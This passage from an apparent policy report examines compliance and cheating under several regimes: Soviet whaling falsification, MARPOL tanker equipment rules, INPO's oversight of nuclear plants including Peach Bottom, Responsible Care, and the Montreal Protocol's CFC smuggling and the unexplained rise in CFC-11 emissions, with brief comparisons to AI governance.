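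The whalers themselves had a great deal to gain from large catches, because planners in Moscow gave every fleet a production target. A crew that met it earned a 25 percent bonus, and one that beat it by 20 percent earned 60 percent. The main target was the estimated weight of the whales killed, whether or not anyone used them. The fishing industry used the same measure, which made more sense there because a boat lands most of each fish.

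When a fleet did well, the ministry often raised its next target. In 1961–62 the ministry told the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet to produce 128,500 tons, and the fleet produced about 141,900. The next year the target was 138,150 tons, and the fleet produced almost 154,000. Captains who fell short risked demotion, and ordinary workers risked losing some of the best-paid jobs in the country.

Inspectors received every type of bonus, including some that the ships' scientists did not. One team wrote in 1967 that its main task was to help fulfil the plan and reduce violations of the whaling rules, but it couldn't do both. In the same report, the team admitted that the fleet would have missed its yearly target if it had followed the rules strictly. On another voyage, inspectors recorded 869 illegal whales but imposed only 91 fines, on 21 people. They paid an average of about 73 roubles each, when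 the average salary in one fleet was 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses.

The government in Moscow also gave conflicting instructions. In 1968 inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet received two coded telegrams at the same time. In one, a deputy minister condemned the killing of undersized sperm whales. The other was a suggestion to add 12,000 tons to the fleet's target. The inspectors threatened the captains with penalties and catches fell sharply, but the ministry then told everyone to work together to meet the plan, and the illegal hunting resumed.

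The whaling had some value to the state, because the country badly needed fats and oil after the war. Two historians of whaling calculated that Soviet fleets spent 2.4 times as much producing whale oil as it would have cost to buy, but they unknowingly used falsified catch figures. Ivashchenko and Clapham think, based on internal accounts, that the new fleets may have been profitable until the late 1960s, but those accounts are hard to interpret because the state set its own prices.

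Suspicion of other countries also played a part. Officials told scientists who asked that all the whaling nations cheated, so any whale a Soviet crew spared would only enrich a foreign capitalist. The fearful angler reasons the same way, and the officials' argument was partly true. But the bonuses would have encouraged overcatching even if every other country had been honest. To work, a penalty on the Soviet state would have had to be large enough to make Moscow change how it paid its whalers.

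### Seventeen years to put observers on board

Norway proposed international observers in the mid-1950s, and the Soviet Union had good reason to resist. A secret scientific report on the 1961–62 season cited figures presented in Moscow, according to which 60 percent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules. The report warned that international control would remove all of these whales from the catch.

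The Soviet delegates seldom opposed observers outright, but they kept raising other matters to settle first. When Norway and the Netherlands temporarily left the convention in 1959, the Soviets declined to discuss a scheme that would not bind everyone. After those countries returned, the Soviets wanted governments to ratify the agreement on national shares. Then they asked to renegotiate the shares, which Japan refused to do until the observer rules were settled. At one stage the Soviet commissioner insisted that only communist countries should supply observers for Soviet ships. The first agreement expired in 1966 before any observer had sailed under it.

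The IWC finally accepted a scheme in 1971 and began it in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had already taken most of its eventual catch. In the 1964–65 season alone, Soviet Antarctic fleets killed 1,018 blue whales, 4,489 humpbacks and 350 right whales, although the IWC already protected all three species.

Large-scale illegal hunting then stopped, but some cheating continued. Soviet and Japanese ships carried observers from each other's countries while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Soviet crews killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year. The crew of a catcher boat with a forbidden whale radioed ahead so that officers could distract the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the carcass. Ivashchenko and colleagues add that the distraction might be a meal with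 plenty of vodka in an officer's cabin.

One fleet also continued to falsify its minke whale figures, recording three small whales as two larger ones. Its crew called the unrecorded animals "green whales". They invented "air whales", which nobody had caught, to make the figures for different areas add up.

Even observers with a conflict of interest seem to have made a difference, since a crew could hide a few blue whales from them more easily than thousands. The size of the effect is uncertain because the IWC also introduced separate limits for each species in 1972, and far fewer whales were left to catch. An earlier case offers a little more support. Norwegians sailed on the first Soviet Antarctic factory ship for its first two seasons, and Ivashchenko and colleagues date the illegal Antarctic catches from the season after they left. But the Soviet crew was also still learning the trade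 during those first two seasons.

### The oil that tankers washed into the sea

Tankers posed a similar problem, but the motive was clearer. After delivering its cargo, a tanker took seawater into some of its empty tanks as ballast to stay stable on the return voyage, and the crew washed out the others. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that about 0.4 percent of the cargo clung to the tanks, or some 400 tons on an average ship. Captains pumped the oily water overboard before reaching port because this was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Tankers discharged a million tons of oil or more each year this way, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

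In 1954 governments agreed on a convention that took effect in 1958. It banned tankers from discharging water containing more than 100 parts per million of oil within about 50 miles of land. Farther out, it generally did not restrict discharges. Ships had to keep an oil record book, which their own officers filled in.

The gain from one illegal discharge was small, but the chance of detection was close to zero, so captains could still have an incentive to defect. Crews could discharge at night, and a pilot who spotted a slick by day couldn't tell whether the water had contained 90 parts per million or 900 when it left the ship. The pilot also had to show which ship had left the slick. Only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute an offence on the high seas, and that country might be thousands of miles away with no oil on its own beaches. Even the oil companies considered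 the early limits impossible to obey.

Governments later adopted limits that were somewhat easier to check and carried them into a new convention, MARPOL, which they negotiated in 1973 and amended in 1978. Near the coast, a discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere, a tanker may release at most 60 litres of oil per mile. At that rate, a captain would have to sail roughly 7,000 miles to discharge 400 tons.

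MARPOL also limits the total discharge on a ballast voyage to 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. For a tanker carrying 100,000 tons, this allows less than 7 tons of oil instead of 400. Inspectors can check compliance in the port where the ship loads its next cargo, because a tanker that arrives with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its residue at sea. But those ports belong to oil-exporting countries, which have little to gain from delaying a customer.

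The oil companies liked this limit because they owned much of the cargo and wanted tanker owners to save the residue. Careful procedures could recover oil worth about $17,000 a voyage, by Mitchell's figures. An independent tanker owner carrying someone else's oil had less reason to care about that saving.

### Rules about the ship itself

MARPOL and its 1978 amendments also required tanker owners to install equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so that ballast never mixes with oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of the cargo itself, which dissolves the residue so that the crew can pump it ashore with the rest. The requirements for large tankers depended on their age:

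| Year of construction | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing |
| 1980–1982 | Segregated ballast tanks |
| After 1982 | Both |

Most shipping countries objected to segregated tanks, which added $5 million to the cost of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, and brought the owner no economic benefit. Mitchell says governments accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. The United States had by then replaced Britain as the main advocate of stronger rules. Mitchell's *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993) attributes the change partly to stronger American preferences and power, and partly to more than fifteen years' experience of failed policies.

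*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compares discharge limits with equipment requirements that had the same purpose. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave the shipping industry strong economic reasons to disobey. Mitchell found much higher compliance with the equipment requirements. By the early 1990s, more than nine in ten large tankers in each of the three age groups had the required equipment.

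The comparison counts against several other explanations. If compliance had depended on how much a country cared about the sea, or on the state of the oil market in a given year, both rules should have been followed about equally. If it had depended on cost, we would expect owners to have avoided segregated tanks, the most expensive requirement. Crude oil washing is weaker evidence because it recovers saleable oil, so some owners might have adopted it anyway.

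American power is harder to rule out. The United States pushed for the equipment rules, and owners who wanted to deliver oil there had to take its views seriously. But it could use that power against a tanker without segregated tanks because its inspectors could see in port that the tanks were missing. It had no comparable way to find out what a tanker had discharged earlier at sea.

### Why owners could hardly cheat

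A captain could discharge oil illegally on any voyage if his crew kept quiet. But an owner who wanted a tanker without segregated tanks needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to approve it and an insurer to cover it, all before it sailed. Classification societies are private bodies that survey ships and certify that they meet technical standards. The shipyard, the society and the insurer would each risk money or reputation by helping the owner, and would receive little of the $5 million he saved.

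If such a ship did get to sea, an inspector in any port could find the violation, since nobody can hide missing tanks at short notice. Port states could prosecute, or they could detain the ship until it no longer threatened the marine environment. A detained tanker earns nothing, so detention hurt the owner at once, without a long trial or any help from the country of registration. Many ports already inspected ships for other reasons, so the extra check cost governments little.

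Mitchell argues that this system prevented violations instead of just deterring them. In a companion article, Mitchell (1994) writes that the rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations". Owners had few chances to weigh the gain from cheating against the risk, because they usually couldn't obtain the gain.

His comparison can't show which difference between the two rules mattered most, because they differed in how visible a breach was, how often one could occur, who had to help and what the penalty was. Tankers with the required equipment can also still pollute. A crew can dump the water used to clean the cargo tanks even if the ship has segregated ballast tanks, and it can neglect the washing equipment. The strictest requirements could not work quickly because they applied only to new ships, and tankers stay in service for decades.

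| Case | Rule in force | First serious breach | Discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | November 1948 | 1948–49 season | November 1993, after suspicions from the early 1950s | 1972, partial |
| Tanker discharges | July 1958 | Unknown, probably very early | No single date | October 1983, when MARPOL took effect |

In whaling, the main repair came 21 years before the Soviet Union's cheating was discovered. Governments could see that a system of national inspectors made cheating easy without having to prove that the Soviet Union was doing it. They also didn't need proof against particular tanker captains to change the rules on oil. If a regime improves its checks only after a breach is proven, the improvement may take a very long time, especially if the existing checks are too weak to prove one.

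Equipment rules work best when a forbidden act depends on something large, expensive and hard to hide. Nuclear safeguards benefit from this to some extent, and proposals to limit AI development by controlling specialised chips rely on the same idea. The obvious equivalent in whaling was the factory ship. The Soviet Union expanded from two Antarctic fleets to four around 1960 while officially limiting itself to 3,000 blue whale units a year. Two fleets could easily have caught that many, but nobody at the IWC formally asked what the other two were for.

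A limit on factory ships would have been far easier to check than a limit on whales. In 1966–67 the Soviet share of the Antarctic quota was 1,067 units, and the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet alone nearly filled it by taking about 1,018. The fleet also took almost 3,500 sperm whales, which didn't count towards the quota. The agreement on shares allowed for three such fleets.

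## Industry self-regulation after Three Mile Island and Bhopal

Shipyards, insurers and private surveyors handled much of the enforcement of the tanker equipment rules. American electricity companies also turned to private inspectors and an insurer after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. American chemical companies agreed on common safety rules after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but for more than a decade they had no independent inspectors and expelled no company for breaking the rules.

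### Why nuclear companies wanted inspectors

At Three Mile Island, the core of one reactor partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. According to the National Academies, an industry committee came to a similar view and recommended an institute to deal with problems in running the plants. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

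After Three Mile Island, every nuclear company had reason to fear the others' mistakes, since another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title describes this position, draws on well over a hundred interviews to trace how the industry improved on the appalling safety practices it had before the accident. The companies also faced a direct financial risk because the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, in effect made plant owners one another's insurers, as the blogger Devanney points out.

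### How INPO grades a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, while looking for a model for oil companies. An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for the one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing their report. INPO inspected every site every two years. It paid its staff about as much as the industry did, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

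INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, and the public never learned the grades. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives, 26 of them by then, in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

Owners also paid less to insure plants with high grades. They insured against damage and interruptions with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company whose customers owned it and shared its losses. A company that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, which none had ever tried to do, and would probably have lost its cover.

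### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, later described the plant's history in a letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), one of the company's top executives, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining. They left some of their frankest criticism out of the formal report and gave it to the chief executive, James Everett, and his chief operating officer at a meeting. They said that supervisors were unwilling to correct their staff, and that plant managers thought head office might overrule them if they were strict.

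INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and listed 431 shortfalls. In January 1986 it gave Peach Bottom a rating of 5. Of the 44 plants it had evaluated since its previous visit, only three others had done as badly. The company's managers had studied the findings and came to the meeting ready to dispute them. They won the argument on four or five findings, which then took up much of the discussion. Pate wrote to Everett afterwards that even if INPO dropped a fifth of the 431 items, Peach Bottom would still have significantly more than most plants. Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response, and promised not to rest until Peach Bottom was among the highest-rated plants.

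In April a follow-up team saw a technical adviser kick the operator of a running reactor behind the knee, making his legs buckle. Supervisors watched and didn't reprimand the adviser. The NRC was also worried. It criticised the company's "defensive attitude" in June, and its chairman met Everett privately in November. That month INPO raised the plant's grade to a 4.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the operating shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported what they saw to managers and, when that achieved nothing, to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running.

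The company then interviewed its staff. At least one employee alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and held rubber band fights. INPO's inspectors had visited only five months before the shutdown and reported some improvement. They may well have missed the worst of it because operators were unlikely to fall asleep while inspectors were present.

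### The change of management

Even after losing the plant, the executives did not believe they were at fault, and their recovery plan concentrated on the operators. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave them what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The chief operating officer told an adviser that the meeting had gone about as expected. INPO inspected the plant again that month, found many of the old problems and gave it another rating of 5. When its team reported to Everett in October, he asked in effect why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised the company.

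On 11 January 1988 Pate bypassed the executives and wrote to the board. He blamed "a lethargic and defensive corporate organization" and observed that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had. He asked for copies to go to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin sent the NRC its copy on 29 January, with a note saying that senior management accepted full responsibility. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling credits INPO with helping to get the company's leadership fired that year.

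The NRC also imposed penalties. In July, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) recommended action against individual operators as well as the company. A $1.25 million fine followed in August, a record according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, two years after closing it.

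INPO warned the company for 27 months before the shutdown. Many of the arrangements that are supposed to make peer pressure work were already in place. The company belonged to a small industry with a shared reputation, INPO's inspectors had found the problem early, and since November 1984 NEIL had required copies of their reports as a condition of insurance. Pate's letter mentions no pressure from NEIL before the shutdown. Peach Bottom kept running in 1986 with a grade of 5, which by 2011 was supposed to trigger a shutdown.

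The NRC contributed mainly its power to close the plant, since its own attempts at persuasion in 1986 had also failed. Even after the shutdown, the executives resisted for another nine months. Pate's letter seems to have succeeded where his earlier ones hadn't because the plant was now idle and he was writing to people who could dismiss the executives. As in responsive regulation, persuasion worked once visible coercion backed it.

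### Responsible Care

The Bhopal plant belonged to the American company Union Carbide, and the leak damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish between chemical companies.

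Canadian companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989. The association required all of its roughly 180 members, which together made most of the industry's output, to take part. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

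Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by 2000. A member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also made it risky for competitors to punish one another.

### Did members pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their emissions of many toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could check whether members did better than other companies. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

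Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence that the program did not speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

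The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The cuts became faster after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, members gained some protection from criticism without doing more to earn it.

### Firms with more to fix

Defenders of Responsible Care can reply that it attracted companies with more to fix, just as hospital patients are sicker than other people, but not because hospitals make them ill. King and Lenox found that firms with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to be members. But they also found that such firms generally improved faster than cleaner ones, probably because they hadn't yet made the easy changes. The reply therefore works only if members' problems were harder to solve as well as bigger.

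Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to allow for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead the chemical company Dow to join Responsible Care. Its plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, although nothing there had changed. If many plants that became members in this way then polluted less than similar plants outside the programme, membership would be a likely reason.

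Their results suggest that companies that found it harder to cut pollution did tend to join Responsible Care. Their final estimate, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, allowed for this and still showed that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so this equalled the loss of about four years of progress. The method could exaggerate the harm if companies under pressure in one place moved their dirtiest work to another, because the plants receiving that work would get dirtier for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care.

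Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on how researchers account for companies' choice to join. An explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. Members may have followed the safety advice because it was useful to them and neglected the rest, as the defection condition would predict in a programme without penalties.

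### Auditors from outside

Some of the industry's customers also doubted the programme. By 2002 member companies could have their work reviewed by people from other companies and the local community, but Chemical Processing's *Responsible Care Meets ISO* reported that sceptics found these reviews too informal and not independent enough. The association decided to bring in professional auditors, and certification became compulsory in 2005.

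The effect of the audits was too small to detect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

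The auditors' task may explain this. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, says they check whether a company has a management system that can drive continual improvement. A company can have such a system and still pollute heavily, much as a tanker with the right equipment can still discharge oil. Andrew King has become more optimistic about the reformed programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that members are now more likely to have environmental management systems that reduce the toxic chemicals they generate. This evidence is about how companies reduce waste, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding that certification left average emissions unchanged.

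### Why the nuclear industry did better

The statistical evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. American plants have had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 credited INPO with reducing unplanned shutdowns. But all the nuclear companies joined, so there is no outside group to compare them with, and the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. Rees and most people in the industry nevertheless think INPO made a large difference, and its inspectors did identify Peach Bottom's problems more than two years before the shutdown.

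| Case | Rule in force | First serious breach | Discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, at Peach Bottom | December 1979 | By December 1984 | December 1984 by INPO; sleeping operators, March 1987 | 1988 to April 1989 |
| Responsible Care | October 1989 | No single date | 2000, by King and Lenox | 2005, with no measurable effect |

The nuclear industry had far fewer companies than the chemical industry. The heads of the nuclear companies could all meet in one room, and each knew whose plant was the worst. The chemical association had about 180 members, and well over a thousand other chemical firms had not joined. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, add that regulation limited competition among the nuclear companies, so a company lost little by helping a weak one. The six companies that signed the White House accord could also meet in one room, but they are direct rivals.

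Nuclear companies also stood to lose more from one another's accidents than chemical companies did. They shared the costs through NEIL and the Price-Anderson Act, while chemical companies mainly shared a bad reputation, which they could improve through publicity as well as cleaner plants. Barnett and King found that Responsible Care reduced the damage that a member's accident did to other chemical firms. This helped the industry but gave members less reason to worry about carelessness at other firms.

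Expulsion was a much weaker threat in the chemical industry than in the nuclear industry. A chemical company that left its association could keep making chemicals, but a nuclear company that left INPO risked losing its insurance. The nuclear industry also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because the NRC could close a plant whose owner ignored INPO. Government agencies regulated chemical plants too, but none enforced the Responsible Care codes.

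Comparing two industries can't show how much each of these differences mattered. Peach Bottom helps a little, because the industry's size, shared liability and insurance were much the same before and after March 1987, and the main change was that the NRC used its power. Coal ash allows another comparison, because electricity companies were responsible for that too. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, they adopted a voluntary plan for storing it after political opposition had blocked regulation, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The industry that created INPO did not regulate itself as well where it had less to fear from the government or from its own members' accidents, though one failure doesn't prove that regulation would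 have prevented it.

INPO now has to deal with companies that were not in the industry when it was founded. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that every American electricity company with a nuclear plant was still a member, but only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The NRC planned to inspect existing plants less often, partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture was strong. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

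## The Montreal Protocol, smuggling and the late return of a banned chemical

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were among the chemical industry's most useful products. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and filled the bubbles in insulating foam. They are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. Sunlight then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, and every country has since joined it.

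### Stricter limits and reasons to accept them

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Governments then tightened it repeatedly.

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End the original CFCs and halons by 2000; add ten more CFCs and carbon tetrachloride; create a fund for poorer countries |
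| Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; add HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | Require licences for imports and exports |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs, a later group of substitutes that warm the climate |

Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports that in return, poorer countries got 10 to 15 more years to comply, which gave them until 2010 to phase out CFCs. The Multilateral Fund, financed by industrialised countries, also helped pay for their factories to switch. China became both the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals and the fund's largest recipient.

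Trade restrictions put countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at a disadvantage. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later had to stop exporting to them. A non-member could get an exemption by submitting data showing that it met the treaty's limits. Refusing to join therefore brought little advantage, whereas a country that left the whaling convention could go on hunting the same whales. Designers of AI treaties also have to find ways to attract reluctant states.

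The limits were deep, since CFC use had been growing and had to fall to zero. But substitutes kept the cost of complying down, and companies in rich countries that had invested in them stood to gain when customers could no longer buy CFCs. The Montreal Protocol's good record is therefore weak evidence about whether states would comply with an equally deep limit on something they could not replace.

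### Smuggling in the 1990s

Deadlines differed between countries, so CFCs were still legal to make in some after others had banned them. The United States also taxed them. By 1994 the tax on CFC-12, the gas used in car air conditioners, was $4.35 a pound, several times the cost of making the gas. Millions of drivers still needed CFC-12 because refilling an old air conditioner was usually cheaper than converting it.

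In January 1995 a Miami grand jury indicted two people for smuggling 100 tons of CFC-12 into the United States. The Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* called it the first known case of its kind under the Clean Air Act, and attributed the black market to the tax on CFCs and their shrinking supply. The tax on 100 tons would have been $870,000 at the 1994 rate.

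Estimates of CFC smuggling in the mid-1990s are partly guesswork, but they commonly ranged from 10,000 to 20,000 tons a year into the United States, with several thousand more entering Europe. The European Union had no tax comparable to the American tax on CFCs. It ended most CFC production at the start of 1995, a year before the treaty required, and the resulting shortage created demand for smuggled CFCs.

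Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty did not limit trade in recycled material. Others declared a cargo to be in transit to another country and then sold it locally. Customs officers could not tell legal and illegal CFCs apart by sight.

The licensing system that governments agreed in 1997 took effect in November 1999. Each member must license imports and exports of new, used and recycled controlled chemicals, so officials can check whether a cargo that left one country as recycled CFCs arrived in another under the same description. The check works only if someone compares the two countries' records. Licensing probably explains only part of the decline in American smuggling, because owners were also scrapping the old cars that needed CFC-12. Licensing also does nothing to stop a factory from selling banned chemicals within its own country.

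### A procedure that lets a country report itself

The treaty's negotiators expected some countries to break the rules but did not agree on what to do about it in 1987. According to Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, the United States proposed an elaborate system near the end of the talks, and some Europeans suspected it of trying to clutter the agenda. Members adopted an interim procedure in 1990 and a final one in 1992. It has four steps:

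1. A government that doubts another's compliance writes to the treaty's secretariat. The secretariat can also raise a case, and a government that cannot comply despite its best efforts can report itself.
2. The secretariat sends the complaint to the government concerned and collects its reply.
3. A committee of ten member governments looks for a solution. The text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) lets the government concerned take part in the discussion but not in drafting the recommendation.
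4. The full membership decides what to do. It can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

At first the committee dealt mainly with missing data. Victor found that it had summoned 16 countries that persistently failed to report, four of which did not cooperate. Half of those it questioned brought some figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. Mauritania supplied data almost at once when it faced losing its money from the fund. But the committee paid little attention to whether the figures were accurate.

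In 1995 the committee received its first formal cases, from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Bulgaria and Poland. All five reported that they were about to miss the deadline for ending CFCs. They did not count as developing countries, so the Multilateral Fund could not pay them. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, offered money if the committee approved each country's plan, and the committee was to review progress regularly. Members also tried to restrict Russia's exports of CFCs, over its objections. Russia closed its last CFC factories at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

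These governments had good reason to report their own breaches, because they could hardly have hidden production at large, known factories, and reporting gave them a chance of aid. The arrangement fits Chayes and Chayes's view that many breaches come from incapacity, although the smugglers, some of whom sold Russian CFCs, broke the rules deliberately.

Norway led a group of members that wanted a tougher procedure. Victor reports that some governments resisted because the limits were strict and they were unsure of meeting them. The committee therefore had experience with governments that reported too little or admitted failure, but none with a serious undeclared breach.

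### A gas that should have been disappearing

CFC-11 was once the standard gas for making insulating foam. Governments reported almost no production after 2006, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster over time as old foam and equipment ran out of gas to leak. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) noticed that the decline was not speeding up. In conference talks in 2016, he was still asking whether changes in the atmosphere could explain the difference.

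In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues published estimates of CFC-11 emissions in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. Sunlight destroys a roughly constant share of the world's CFC-11 each year, so scientists can estimate emissions by adding the amount destroyed to the change in the amount remaining. By this method, emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

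The estimate assumes that air circulates the same way every year. When Montzka and colleagues used models with real weather records, they found that changes in circulation could explain up to half of the apparent rise. But those changes could not explain why the gap in CFC-11 levels between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had widened by about 50 percent. Most CFC-11 comes from the north and takes time to spread south, so a wider gap suggests new northern emissions.

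Air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the extra CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also tended to contain more of other industrial gases, and winds had carried that air from the region.

The emissions could also have come from demolished buildings, whose old foam contains CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues thought this unlikely because demolition should have raised emissions first in the rich countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions had been falling. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

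### Finding the factories

A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent measurements from stations on islands in South Korea and Japan, and four computer models, to trace polluted air back to its source. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

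Investigators had already traced CFC-11 to Chinese factories by other means. In June 2018, the New York Times' *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to China* reported on Xingfu, an industrial town in Shandong. Some factory owners there admitted using CFC-11, and one said he had not known it was illegal, according to Live Science. An expert doubted that Xingfu's factories could explain the whole increase in emissions.

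The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 25 Chinese companies that made foam or its ingredients. Of the 21 that replied, 18 said they used CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) described this as common practice across the industry. That is a strong claim to base on so few firms, but laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples from three of them.

EIA distributed its findings at a treaty meeting that July. China's delegation denounced them as baseless accusations from unreliable sources. By November, as Yang recounts, China was admitting that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting chemicals was "extremely weak".

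Chinese officials continued to dispute the scale. In Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, argued that emissions of 7,000 tonnes would imply the use of tens of thousands of tonnes. By one estimate, foam makers release only a tenth of the gas they use, so they would have needed 70,000 tonnes a year, more than China's production quota for the legal alternative.

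The amount of CFC-11 needed to explain the emissions depends on how much gas escapes early. Montzka and colleagues later used industry estimates that 4 to 10 percent is lost during production and 17 to 50 percent during foam-making. At those rates, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would require about 13,000 to 34,000 tonnes of CFC-11. That is still a large illegal industry, but it would fit within the Chinese market.

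Chinese government inspectors found only a tiny part of the illegal CFC-11 production. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) lists three secret factories, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop. Officials seized about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 from two of the three. Either the inspectors missed most of the producers, or many had already stopped.

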